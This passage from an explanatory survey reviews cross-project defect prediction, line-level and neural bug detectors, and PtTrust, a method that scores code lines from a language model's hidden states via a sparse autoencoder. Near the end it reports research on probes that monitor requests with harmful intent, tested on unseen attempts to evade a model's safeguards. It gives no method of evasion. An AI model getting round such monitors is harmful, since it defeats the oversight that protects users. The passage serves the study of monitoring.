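4. Train on the selected source metrics and put the matched target metrics in their place at test time.

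Some matched metrics look arbitrary, such as the number of methods a Java class can call and the number of distinct operands in a C function. High values of either metric went with more faults, so the model that used this pair had an AUROC of about 0.94.

The best-known result, from Nam and Kim, is that about 68% of transferred predictions matched or beat within-project ones. Their 28 data sets gave 600 possible pairings, but for 378 of these the method found no metrics similar enough to match. In the remaining 222, the transferred model was significantly better in 147 and tied in 3. Those 150 pairings are 68% of the 222 but only 25% of all 600.

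The within-project models were also often weak, because each was trained on a random half of its data set. The smallest data set had 36 functions, only 8 of them faulty, which left about four faulty examples for training. Five small programs from the Turkish appliance company, with 36 to 121 functions each, accounted for 66 of the 147 wins. On the five data sets with more than 900 modules, the transferred model won only 3 of 30 comparisons. These counts suggest that the method is most useful where a project has very little data of its own, although there are exceptions in both directions, and Nam and Kim saw no relation between a target's size and the method's performance.

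An extended study by Nam, Fu and colleagues (2017), also called *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*, added more baselines. Between 47.2% and 83.1% of its predictions were better than or comparable to the baseline's, depending on the baseline. They also found that a few hundred modules are enough to match the metrics.

### Ranks and pooled data

Zhang and co-authors (2014) built what they called a "universal" model from 1,398 projects on SourceForge and Google Code. They grouped projects with similar characteristics and replaced each metric value with its rank from 1 to 10 within the group. A 77-line file in a project of short files and a 2,500-line file in a project of long ones can then both rank near the middle. This removes differences of scale but also discards any information in the absolute values. According to Kamei and colleagues, the model performed about as well as within-project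 models.

Kamei and colleagues tried merging data from several projects to train a single model, and also training a model on each project and combining the predictions. Both methods tended to perform about as well as a model trained on the target project. Training on the single most similar project was less reliable, although it achieved at least 88% of the within-project AUROC in every case. A model's performance on its own project had almost no correlation with how well it transferred (0.036).

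Pooling training data from several projects is one of the few fixes that can help when the relation between code and faults varies between projects. Training on Bugzilla and ten other projects reduces the weight of patterns that hold only in Bugzilla and keeps those that most of the projects share. Pooling doesn't help if the target project differs from most of the training projects.

Turhan and colleagues had also pooled several projects, and their models wrongly flagged 64% of the defect-free modules. This is compatible with Kamei and colleagues' result, because they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. Pooled data may give a good ranking and still produce far too many false alarms at a fixed cut-off.

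### A baseline that only counts lines

*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (Zhou et al., 2018) compared published cross-project models with two rules that need no training data. ManualDown ranks the largest modules as the most likely to be faulty, and ManualUp ranks the smallest first. On the original papers' data sets and measures, these rules performed as well as or better than most of the published models, including many of the newest.

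This result undermines much of the field's reported progress. Researchers had usually shown that a new method was better than earlier cross-project methods, but these improvements mean little if a line count would have done as well from the start. The result also suggests why transfer works at all. Larger modules contain more faults in most projects, so a model that has learned little more than this will transfer to most of them and fail on exceptions such as Velocity.

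In *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2020), Ni, Xia and colleagues objected that Zhou and colleagues had copied the trained models' scores from the original papers, which used different experimental settings, and had compared each model on only a few measures. Ni's team re-ran four of the best methods from Herbold's benchmark and the size rules on 82 data sets. The table compares the four trained methods with ManualDown, which flags the larger half of the modules.

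| Collection | AUROC, trained | AUROC, ManualDown | False alarms, trained | False alarms, ManualDown | Share of all code in the flagged half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM (5 data sets) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.73 | 4–13% | 43% | 92% |
| NASA (12) | 0.53–0.70 | 0.74 | 1–5% | 46% | 86% |
| PROMISE (62) | 0.58–0.59 | 0.73 | 13–26% | 38% | 91% |
| ReLink (3) | 0.60–0.68 | 0.74 | 17–21% | 33% | 93% |

In the fairer comparison, size alone still ranked classes better, although the differences on ReLink and some of those on NASA were not statistically significant. But ManualDown does little to help a team with limited time. On AEEEM, the half of the classes it flagged contained 74% of the faulty ones but 92% of the code, so a team reading them would find fewer faulty classes than if it read 92% of the code at random.

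A team using ManualUp reads the smallest modules first. By the time it has read a fifth of the code, it has found 18–28% of the faulty modules, compared with 7–31% for the trained methods and 5–10% for ManualDown. But it has also had to open more than half of all the modules, compared with about a fifth for the trained methods. On the NASA data, it would check an average of 1,268 fault-free modules before reaching the first faulty one.

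Ni and colleagues then proposed EASC, which combines a trained model with module size. A simple classifier trained on other projects gives each module a risk score. EASC ranks modules by score × lines when inspection effort doesn't matter and by score / lines when it does, always placing the modules it flags as faulty ahead of the rest. In most cases it matched or beat ManualDown on measures that ignore effort and clearly beat ManualUp on those that account for it. This is good evidence that labels from other projects can improve on ranking by size alone, although the earlier models had the same labels and ranked modules less well than size did.

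A similar dispute arose over predicting defects in single commits. Yibiao Yang and co-authors reported in 2016 that untrained predictors beat trained ones when inspection effort is taken into account. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, repeated the analysis project by project and found that the trained predictors did slightly better.

The objection also applies to heterogeneous prediction. Chen and colleagues compared five such methods, including Nam and Kim's, with five methods that use no labels, on 34 projects. None of the heterogeneous methods was significantly better than the simple size rules, whether or not the measure took effort into account. The two groups tended to catch different faulty modules, so combining them may work better than choosing between them, as EASC also suggests.

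### Drift over time

A project also changes during development, so even data from its own past can be a poor basis for predicting later defects. In data that Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) compiled for *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, the share of faulty classes in the XML parser Xerces rose from 15% to 74% between two releases four months apart. A cut-off that suited the first release would have been badly wrong for the second.

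Many cross-project experiments ignore dates and may train on a release from 2010 to predict bugs in one from 2009, which no team could do in practice. Bangash and colleagues trained five methods only on earlier releases and tested them on later ones, leaving a six-month gap so that bugs had time to be found. F1 varied considerably with the period tested, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09. AUROC was steadier, with standard deviations below 0.05, as expected if much of the drift is in the base rate, but it averaged only 0.55 to 0.58 for four of the methods. The fifth reached 0.64 without any bug labels from other projects, because it makes its own labels by counting how many of a module's metrics are above the project's median.

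## Do line-level and neural bug detectors transfer better?

Most of the predictors so far score whole files, functions or commits, using measurements that people chose. Some later detectors score single lines, and some use neural networks that learn features from the source text. The detectors in this section analyse code that someone else wrote, usually a human developer, so none uses the internal states of a model that produced the code.

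### From files to lines

Even when a warning about a file is correct, a developer still has many lines to check. In *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique*, Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2020) studied 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. They counted a line as faulty if a bug fix later removed it. Typically, 1.2% to 2.5% of the lines in a faulty file were faulty. In the Camel project, 46% of the faulty files had just one faulty line.

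Their method, LineDP, gets line predictions out of a file-level model:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a file is faulty from how often each token occurs in it.
2. For each file that the classifier flags, apply LIME, a general technique for explaining a prediction. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the file and fits a simple linear model to the results, which estimates how much each token raised the score.
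3. Flag every line that contains one of the riskiest tokens.

LineDP needs no line labels for training, but it scores a token as equally risky everywhere in the file, so it also flags lines that use a suspicious variable name correctly.

When Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues trained LineDP on one release and tested it on the next, it had a median recall of 0.62 and a false-alarm rate of 0.48. At those rates, in a file of 1,000 lines with 20 faulty ones, it would flag about 12 faulty lines and 470 sound ones. About 2.6% of the flagged lines would be faulty, compared with 2% of all lines. LineDP's ranking was somewhat more useful, since the top 20% of lines contained 26% of the faulty ones. Results within a single release were almost the same, so moving to a new version did little harm, but performance was weak in both settings. The team didn't test LineDP on other projects.

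DeepLineDP, a later method, replaces token counts with a neural network that processes the tokens in order. As *BAFLineDP* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the network learns to predict whether a file is faulty, and an attention layer weights each token by its contribution to that prediction. These weights determine which lines rank as the riskiest. As in LineDP, the line scores are a by-product of predicting faulty files.

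Qiu and colleagues objected that DeepLineDP computes these weights from one line at a time, while many faults involve several lines. In their example, one line fetches a name that may be missing, and a later line computes its length without checking whether it exists. Their method, BAFLineDP, starts with line vectors from CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code. It then adds information from the lines before and after each line, and scores the line by how strongly it interacts with that context.

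### Testing the same releases both ways

Qiu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how much performance line-level predictors lose across projects, using the same nine projects. They trained a model on each project's first release, used the second to select the best version, and tested it on the later ones, which gave 14 within-project tests. They also tested the other eight projects' models on each of those 14 releases, which gave 112 cross-project tests, so the within-project and cross-project averages cover the same code.

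| Average result for BAFLineDP | Same project, later release | Different project |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for files | 0.793 | 0.789 |
| Faulty lines found in the top-ranked 20% of code | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Code a developer must read to find 20% of the faulty lines | 20.0% | 20.1% |

BAFLineDP performs about equally well within and across projects. The three older methods in the comparison, including DeepLineDP, did worse than BAFLineDP in both settings, but the best of them did no worse across projects than within them. Judging from BAFLineDP's reported lead, that method found about 33% of the faulty lines within projects and 35% across them.

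The loss may be small partly because the within-project models were also at a disadvantage. They were trained on a project's first release and tested on its third or a later one, by which time the project may have changed considerably. Training on the most recent release would probably have given them an advantage. Herbold and colleagues' cross-validation, by contrast, was biased in favour of within-project models.

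Absolute performance is also low. Suppose a release has 300,000 lines, 900 of them faulty. A developer who reads the top-ranked 60,000 lines would find about 355 faulty ones, or one in every 170 lines, compared with one in every 333 when reading at random.

The result in the last row of the table is no better than chance, because reading in random order also takes about 20% of the code to find 20% of the faulty lines. Yet BAFLineDP finds almost 40% of the faulty lines in the top fifth on average. Both results are possible if its ranking works well on some releases and very badly on others, so the averages may hide large differences between projects.

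The pretrained features helped only slightly with transfer. When Qiu and colleagues replaced CodeBERT with Doc2Vec, an older way of turning text into vectors, the share of faulty lines in the top 20% of code fell to 34.6% within projects and 33.6% across them. CodeBERT thus improved both results by about five or six percentage points and removed the one-point loss across projects.

### Simple rules for lines

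Counting lines of code had been a surprisingly strong baseline for file-level prediction. In *Code-line-level Bugginess Identification*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested line-level methods against a simple baseline too.

The team inspected faulty lines from the LineDP data by hand. These lines tended to be long and contain many function calls, and many had control structures such as "if", "for" and "while". Their method, GLANCE, picks files that are likely to be faulty, then ranks the lines in them by these features. To choose the files, one version takes the largest, another adjusts that rule for inspection effort, and a third uses logistic regression trained on an earlier release.

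GLANCE performed about as well as existing methods or better on eight measures, tested on 142 releases of 19 Apache projects. The comparison included LineDP, methods that look for improbable tokens, and widely used rule-based tools. Guo and colleagues concluded that the field had made less progress than its literature suggested. GLANCE still raised many false alarms. It may also have had a small advantage, because the team designed its rules after studying faulty lines from projects that probably overlap with the 19 test projects.

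GLANCE was tested only on later releases of the same project, so the result isn't direct evidence about cross-project transfer. But two of its three versions use no bug labels, so they have no training project to overfit to.

Newer methods outperform LineDP and DeepLineDP. Bugsplorer, introduced in *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023), learns from labels for individual lines instead of deriving line scores from a file prediction. *Refining Code-Line-Level Bugginess Identification* (2025) combines the kind of features GLANCE uses with the kind DeepLineDP learns.

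*An Empirical Study on Line-Level Software Defect Prediction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent neural models on 32 releases of nine projects. Bugsplorer generally did best, except on the number of clean lines a developer reads before the first faulty one. The models' ranking on later versions of the same project differed from their ranking on other projects, so a team can't rely on within-project results to choose a model for a new project. Adding hand-designed features significantly improved the neural models, which suggests that the learned features missed useful information.

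### Vulnerability detectors and their data

Security researchers have also tested neural detectors on unfamiliar projects. These detectors usually classify a whole C or C++ function as vulnerable or safe. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) built a large data set called DiverseVul and kept some projects entirely out of training. Their models did much worse on these projects than on new functions from projects they had trained on. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a new project, because the language and labelling method stay the same.

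Such a drop may overstate the real loss, because two problems can inflate the in-distribution result. The first is that developers often copy functions within and between projects, so a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data. A model can then get the answer right by recognising the text.

The second is mislabelling. A common method marks every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but these fixes often change functions that weren't vulnerable, for example to match a new parameter. A model trained on these labels partly learns which functions security patches tend to change. It may score well on test data with the same errors and then fail where the labels are accurate.

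In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to correct both problems with a data set called PrimeVul. They removed duplicates, labelled functions more strictly and tested on later code. A seven-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul, an older data set, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. Because the data sets differ in several ways, this drop doesn't measure cross-project loss. It does suggest that some of the high scores in earlier work came from flaws in the data. If so, a later fall on new projects would overstate how much real skill failed to transfer.

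### Language models that read other people's code

Rozanov ran human-written code through a language model and trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states for each line. The method is technically similar to a probe, except that the model isn't processing its own output.

To test transfer, Rozanov trained on PypiBugs, a set of bugs in Python packages, and tested on a new set called BugsEval. It has 121 recent bugs in 67 files from 12 public projects, including the web framework FastAPI and the progress-bar library tqdm. Two colleagues marked the faulty lines by hand. A file counts as a hit if at least one faulty line is among the K highest-scored lines.

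| Model | Top-1, PypiBugs | Top-1, BugsEval | Top-5, PypiBugs | Top-5, BugsEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 6.3% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.1% | 13.8% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 13.8% | 36.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B with extra trained layers | 8.6% | 9.2% | 37.1% | 29.2% |

All five models had a higher Top-1 score and a lower Top-5 score on the new projects. Rozanov takes this to mean that the core features of a bug carry over to new code, while catching the full range of bugs gets harder. There is too little data to support much of that. One file changes a score by about 1.5 percentage points, so the best model's Top-1 gain amounts to two or three files and its Top-5 drop to about five. The five models were also tested on the same files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would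 be.

The two test sets may also differ in difficulty. BugsEval has almost two bugs per file, and hits are easier in files with more faulty lines. Rozanov doesn't report checking whether any of the 12 projects also appear in PypiBugs. Even if none do, the underlying language model was probably trained on code from some of these well-known projects, so they would be new to the small classifier but not to the model that supplies its input. The test is encouraging because performance didn't collapse, but it can't rule out a moderate loss.

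Another of Rozanov's experiments shows that learned features can fail to transfer even between files in the same data set. Instead of adding a classifier, he fine-tuned a language model to write out the numbers of the faulty lines. On Defects4J, the model's Top-1 score was 21.7% on its training files and 0% on the test files, because it had memorised its training examples.

### Harder code without a change of training data

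A general-purpose language model can also look for bugs without training on bug labels. Rao and Chimalakonda point to agents such as SWE-agent, which rely on pretraining to find and repair faults. Because the model has no labelled source project, it has no cross-project drop in performance in the usual sense, but it may still do much worse on real software than on small exercises.

Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, measured this difference by asking four models to list the faulty lines in Java code from Defects4J and HumanEval-Java. HumanEval-Java is a set of 163 short programs with bugs inserted by hand. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every faulty line and no others. They asked each model about each bug 13 times and estimated the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

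The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 68.7% of the HumanEval-Java bugs but only 5.8% of those in Defects4J. Adding the bug report to the prompt raised its success on Defects4J to 23.9%, so part of the difficulty was that the source code alone often doesn't show what the program was supposed to do.

Defects4J also has more bugs that span several lines, which makes an exact match harder. This explains only part of the gap, because the success rate still fell from 77.0% to 10.1% in files with a single faulty line. File length is another likely cause, since longer code gives a model many more lines to choose from. The token counts that Xiao and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 mini work out to about 340 input tokens per HumanEval-Java bug and more than 8,000 per Defects4J bug.

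Familiarity may also have helped the models on the easier set, because HumanEval is very widely published and they may have seen correct versions of its programs. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better on both sets.

Xiao and colleagues also tested LineDef, a neural line-level predictor trained on other projects. They set it to flag as many lines as were truly faulty. Its F1 was 12.5% on HumanEval-Java and 2.3% on Defects4J. Both data sets were new to LineDef, so a change of project alone can't explain the difference. The language models' scores fell by a similar factor, with Gemini's F1 going from 69.7% to 11.3%. If a predictor trained on short exercises shows a fall of this size on real projects, poor transfer may not explain all of it.

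### Did finer predictions or learned features reduce the loss?

In their work on matching bug reports to files, Rao and Chimalakonda also tested whether the choice of neural network matters. They ran three models on the same 63 pairs from 13 Python projects.

Adding another project's bugs to the few available from the target project made TRANP-CNN, a convolutional network, worse in 9.5% of project pairs. BLAZE, which uses features from a pretrained code model, and COOBA, which trains its features to look alike in both projects, each got worse in 30.2% of pairs. COOBA's approach is a neural version of older methods that align metrics. Its small average gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

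Any two of the models agreed only about half the time on whether a given pair would help or harm, so a team can't rely on one model's results to choose a training project for another model. Each model was compared with its own version trained on less data, so the rates don't show that TRANP-CNN was the most accurate of the three. A model that starts with good pretrained features may have less to gain.

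Predicting bugs in methods rather than whole files has not removed the older problems either. In *Method-Level Bug Prediction*, Chowdhury, Uddin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 770,000 Java methods from 49 projects. Their suggestions for better predictors include cleaning the labels, allowing for changes over time and choosing similar projects for training, which researchers had already proposed for file-level predictors.

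The best evidence for improved transfer is the near-zero cross-project loss that Qiu and colleagues found. Line-level prediction can't explain this result, because the same model also lost almost nothing when it predicted files. Pretrained features explain at most a small part of it, because the loss was only one percentage point without them. A weaker within-project baseline is at least as good an explanation. Learned features have made detectors more accurate in some comparisons, but there is no good evidence that either learned features or line-level prediction reliably reduces the cross-project loss.

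## How does PtTrust score lines, and does it transfer to new tasks and languages?

PtTrust scores the lines of a program using the internal states of the language model that wrote it. Huang and colleagues developed it because earlier classifiers built on internal states learned from small labelled data sets and often failed on other tasks. They labelled faulty lines only in Python programs, then tested PtTrust on code editing, translation and repair, partly in Java. It usually beat the alternatives they tried. Their tests don't show how much accuracy it lost on the new tasks and language, or why it did better than an ordinary probe.

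### Compressing the hidden states

Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues run existing code through the language model and record its hidden states at a layer in the first quarter of the network. They keep only the states at newline tokens, about 280,000 of nearly 9.9 million. They argue that this reduces the influence of whichever token the model is processing.

Each state is long (8,192 numbers for Code Llama), and a classifier with thousands of inputs and a few hundred labelled programs can easily fit accidents of its training data. So the team first shortens the states with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a sparse one, only a few of the numbers in the code, called features, can differ from zero at a time. PtTrust uses a version called TopK. For a hidden state s, it computes

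z = TopK(W_enc(s − b_pre) + b_enc)

ŝ = W_dec z + b_pre

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. The vector z is the code that later steps use, and ŝ is the rebuilt state. The reconstruction loss, ‖s − ŝ‖², is small when z preserves most of the information in s.

A code that rebuilds the state well could still leave out whether the line is correct. The team therefore adds a contrastive loss, which compares a correct line xᵢ with a faulty counterpart xⱼ:

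max(0, ε − ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖)²

Here f(x) is the network's representation of a line and ε is a minimum distance. If ε is 1 and the two representations are 0.4 apart, the loss is 0.36. If they are at least 1 apart, the loss is zero. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so the features should both describe the line and change when someone introduces a bug.

The pairs come from three collections. HumanEvalPack has the HumanEval problems in six programming languages, with bugs inserted by hand. DebugBench has 4,253 buggy programs with corrections, in three languages. The third collection has about 2,358 LeetCode problems in four languages but no marked bugs, so the team made faulty versions by swapping two lines within a program, swapping lines between programs, or deleting a line. A deleted line has no state, so the line after it counts as faulty.

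Huang and colleagues describe this stage as fully unsupervised. That description fits the reconstruction loss, but the contrastive loss needs pairs in which one version is known to be buggy. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on which version is buggy, but it still trains the features to respond to bugs.

Klassert criticises PtTrust for relying on the newline state, which may miss signals about reliability that appear while the model is writing the line, and for using only early layers. Huang and colleagues chose an early layer because previous research had linked such layers to high-level decisions, and they acknowledge that many other layers remain untested. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) give some reason to test them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, they searched all 26 layers of a small model for features that predict whether its code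 will be correct, and the best ones came from layers 16 and 19.

### Learning to rank the lines

In the second stage, the language model writes answers to 368 Python tasks: the HumanEval problems, which ask for new code, and repair tasks from HumanEvalPack and QuixBugs, a collection of small buggy programs. The team records the newline states as the model writes, converts them to codes with the frozen autoencoder, and marks the faulty lines in the wrong answers.

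A small neural network then learns to rank each program's lines by risk. Its loss function, NeuralNDCG, uses a smooth approximation of sorting, so ordinary training methods can improve the order directly. The target score is zero for correct lines and higher for faulty ones, with longer faulty lines scoring above shorter ones.

This preference for long lines helps on the team's main measure, the Top-K hit rate, which is the share of faulty tokens that the K highest-scored lines contain. Guo and colleagues had already found that faulty lines in human-written Java tend to be long. Sorting lines by length would therefore have been a useful baseline, but the team didn't include it.

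### Results on three tests

The tests use Code Llama (2023) and StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder (both 2024), each with its own autoencoder and ranking network. In EditEval, the model has to change Python code to meet a new requirement. In the Code Lingua tasks, it has to translate code between Python and Java. In Defects4J, it tries to repair single functions from real Java projects.

The plain probe is a small network of the same design that takes the uncompressed hidden states as input. The token-probability baseline averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens in each line. The table gives the share of faulty tokens in the riskiest line.

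| Test | Model | PtTrust | Plain probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditEval | Code Llama | 0.349 | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| EditEval | StarCoder2 | 0.302 | 0.202 | 0.239 |
| EditEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.287 | 0.214 | 0.257 |
| Code Lingua | Code Llama | 0.223 | 0.142 | 0.040 |
| Code Lingua | StarCoder2 | 0.216 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Code Lingua | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| Defects4J | Code Llama | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.262 |
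| Defects4J | StarCoder2 | 0.207 | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Defects4J | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.193 | 0.124 | 0.254 |

PtTrust beat the plain probe in every row, and also in every comparison of the top three and top five lines. It beat token probability in 22 of 27 comparisons, and all five losses were on Defects4J. The gap there was wide with Qwen2.5-Coder, where PtTrust's top five lines held 43% of the faulty tokens and the token-probability baseline's top five held 59%.

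Huang and colleagues suggest that PtTrust had too few examples of faulty repairs to learn from. Qwen2.5-Coder produced only 60 in the labelled data, all in Python. More labels might help, but a company that applies such a tool to a new kind of code will often have too few as well, a shortage that doesn't affect the token-probability baseline.

The plain probe is the closest equivalent of a classical defect predictor applied to a new project. It did worse than token probability in six of the nine rows, so on EditEval and Defects4J, training on labels brought no benefit over a method that uses no labels. The team likewise warns that stakeholders "should exercise caution when applying learning-based risk classifiers", especially when the data in use may differ from the training data. They exempt PtTrust from this warning because of its first training stage.

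Some of PtTrust's leads are also small. Qwen2.5-Coder got only 60 of the EditEval tasks wrong. If the hit rate is an average over those 60 programs, PtTrust's lead of 0.030 over token probability amounts to fewer than two programs. On Code Lingua, where the same model got 107 translations wrong, the lead of 0.146 amounts to about 16.

### How much better than random?

Huang and colleagues don't report what random guessing would score, but we can estimate it roughly from their figures. With random picks, each additional line raises the score by the same amount on average, while a useful ranking gains more from its first line than from later ones.

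On Code Lingua with Code Llama, the token-probability baseline captured 4.0% of the faulty tokens by picking one line, 15.2% with three and 26.8% with five. The first line captured slightly less than the later ones, which each added almost 6 percentage points on average. Random picks would do about as well on programs of roughly 20 lines. LookBack Lens, which uses the model's attention weights, captured 5.1%, 14.2% and 25.2%, an even steadier gain per line.

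PtTrust captured 22.3% with its top-ranked line, about 10% with each of the next two and 5% with each of the two after that. So its first choice was probably about four times as good as a random one, which is good evidence that it found a real signal in the translated code. Its fivefold lead over token probability is less impressive, because that baseline seems to have been no better than guessing on this test.

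Top-5 scores on EditEval are high for every method, probably because the programs are so short that any five lines contain much of the fault. With Qwen2.5-Coder, PtTrust reached 0.728 and token probability reached 0.717. Even LookBack Lens, which was weak elsewhere, reached 0.594.

All these figures come from programs already known to be wrong. A developer would either need to know first that a program has a fault or have to check the riskiest lines of correct programs too.

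### What "cross-language" means here

The second stage uses labels only for Python, but the first stage also covered other languages. Its training data included pairs of correct and buggy programs from HumanEvalPack and the LeetCode solutions, both of which contain Java. PtTrust's ranking network was therefore never trained on labelled Java lines, but the features it used to score Java had been trained to separate correct Java from faulty Java. The language models had also been pretrained on large amounts of code.

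This form of transfer is still useful because a company may have years of bug fixes in several languages but very few labelled mistakes by its language model, which is the situation PtTrust is designed for. But it doesn't show that the method would work on a language missing from both stages.

None of the three tests changes only the language, also. EditEval stays in Python and changes only the task. A translation into Java changes both the task and the language. Defects4J changes the language and the kind of code, but repair is a familiar task because the labelled data included Python repairs. HumanEvalPack would have made a language-only test possible because it has the same problems in six languages, so a ranking network could have learned from the Python repairs and then scored the Java ones.

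The evaluation also lacks an in-distribution result, such as the score of a similar network trained on labelled Java repairs. Without it, a Top-1 of 0.193 could mean that the predictor transferred badly or that the faults are hard to find even with the right training data. The second explanation is plausible because, in Xiao and colleagues' work on fault localisation, general-purpose models without such training also did far worse on Defects4J than on short exercises.

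The results provide little evidence about transfer between projects, again because Huang and colleagues report one average for two merged versions of the data set. All the Defects4J projects were new to the ranking network, but an average can't show whether PtTrust worked well on some and failed on others, as the file-level models did.

### How reliable are the labels?

Huang and colleagues compared each failed Defects4J repair with the known correct code and marked the differences. For HumanEval, EditEval and Code Lingua, they asked GPT-4o to identify the faulty lines. They then had GPT-4o repair the program and ran the tests. Where the repair failed, they checked a sample of the labels by hand.

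Across the three models, GPT-4o failed to fix 185 of 373 wrong translations in Code Lingua, compared with 35 of 219 wrong edits in EditEval. The team examined 42 of the failed translations and found that GPT-4o had marked the wrong lines in 10. If this share holds for the other failed translations, about 12% of all the Code Lingua labels are wrong. The true figure could be higher, because GPT-4o may have marked the wrong lines even in a successful repair and fixed the code by rewriting others.

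Huang and colleagues consider the labels reliable overall, and random mistakes would usually lower PtTrust's score. Consistent labelling habits are more of a concern, because PtTrust may have partly learned which lines GPT-4o tends to mark. GPT-4o labelled part of the training data and all of two test sets, and PtTrust beat token probability in every comparison on those test sets. It lost only on Defects4J, where the labels came from a comparison with human fixes. GPT-4o's habits can't be the whole explanation, since the plain probe learned from the same labels and still did poorly on Code Lingua with two of the three models.

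### Whole programs

The team also used the features to predict whether a whole program was correct, with the state at the last token as input. PtTrust had the highest accuracy in seven of nine cases. But accuracy depends heavily on the base rate. For comparison, the accuracy of a trivial rule that always predicts the more common outcome can be calculated from the number of wrong programs in each test set.

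| Test | Model | PtTrust | Plain probe | Token probability | Always the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditEval | Code Llama | 0.593 | 0.516 | 0.552 | 0.588 |
| EditEval | StarCoder2 | 0.622 | 0.606 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| EditEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.586 | 0.691 |
| Code Lingua | Code Llama | 0.508 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.544 |
| Code Lingua | StarCoder2 | 0.595 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.520 |
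| Code Lingua | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.548 | 0.577 | 0.617 | 0.572 |

PtTrust beat the trivial rule in three of these six cases, once by half a percentage point. On Defects4J, its accuracy ranged from 0.355 with Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.845 with StarCoder2. The plain probe's accuracy fell to 0.154 with Qwen2.5-Coder, so reversing all its predictions would have given 0.846.

As in the older cross-project experiments, the cut-offs probably no longer fitted, because the team had chosen them on the Python training data. The features may still have ranked the programs reasonably well. The published results give users little reason to trust PtTrust's classification of a whole program, but the line rankings depend on that classification or on some other sign that the program is wrong.

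### Do the features depend on the language?

Huang and colleagues also compared the autoencoder's features directly. They averaged the features for each language (Python, C++ and Java) in each of two collections, LeetCode and HumanEvalPack, and measured the distances between the averages. The averages for one language in the two collections were farther apart than those for two languages in the same collection, except for Python and Java in HumanEvalPack with Code Llama. Only the Java solutions in that collection begin with a class declaration, and the team suspects that Code Llama's states reflect this difference.

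They take this as a sign that the features capture information about the task and not just the syntax of a language. The finding is mildly encouraging for transfer between languages, but it is a warning about transfer to a new data set, which almost every practical use involves, because the inputs to the ranking network shift more when the data set changes than when the language does. Both data sets were also part of the autoencoder's training data, so code from outside them could differ even more. Similar averages also don't guarantee transfer, because faulty lines can differ from correct lines in different ways in two sets of programs.

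In a second analysis, the team subtracted the average feature values of correct lines from those of faulty lines for each model and labelled data set. In each model, one feature stood out as more active on faulty lines across tasks and in both Python and Java. If that result holds up, it is the study's most direct evidence for a fault signal that doesn't depend on the programming language.

The team chose these features after looking at all the data sets, including the test sets. A difference in averages can also be consistent but too small to be useful, and a feature might respond to something that often accompanies faults, such as line length or complexity. To check, one could rank lines in new data by a single feature and compare the result with a ranking by length.

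### Does a sparse autoencoder make probes transfer better?

Huang and colleagues credit the first training stage for PtTrust's advantage over the plain probe. But that stage changes several things at once. It makes the hidden states shorter and sparse, and it trains PtTrust on hundreds of thousands of extra lines in several languages, many in correct and buggy pairs. The plain probe learns only from the 368 Python tasks. The researchers didn't train a version of PtTrust without the contrastive loss, or a plain probe that also learns from the pairs. Research on other subjects has tested sparse autoencoders more directly, and most of it doesn't show that they help probes transfer.

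Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, training probes on 113 classification data sets with topics from grammar to news headlines. PtTrust's main argument for using sparse features is that they help when labels are scarce. The researchers tested this idea with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and found that sparse features didn't help on average. The researchers then changed the inputs of eight data sets after training, for example by translating the text, and logistic regression on the full hidden states generally did better than probes on sparse features.

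In one of their examples, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French words at all. By analogy, a feature that detects a typical Python mistake may not respond to the equivalent mistake in Java.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected probes on sparse features to transfer better than plain probes, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In 2025 they tested this on requests with harmful intent, using attempts to evade the model's safeguards that the probes had not seen in training. A plain probe was almost perfect on this new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes on about 20 sparse features matched it on familiar data but were clearly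 worse on the new data.

They also trained a plain probe on the states that the autoencoder had rebuilt. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original states when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on new data. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed, so testing only on familiar data would have missed the problem. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between sparse and plain probes.

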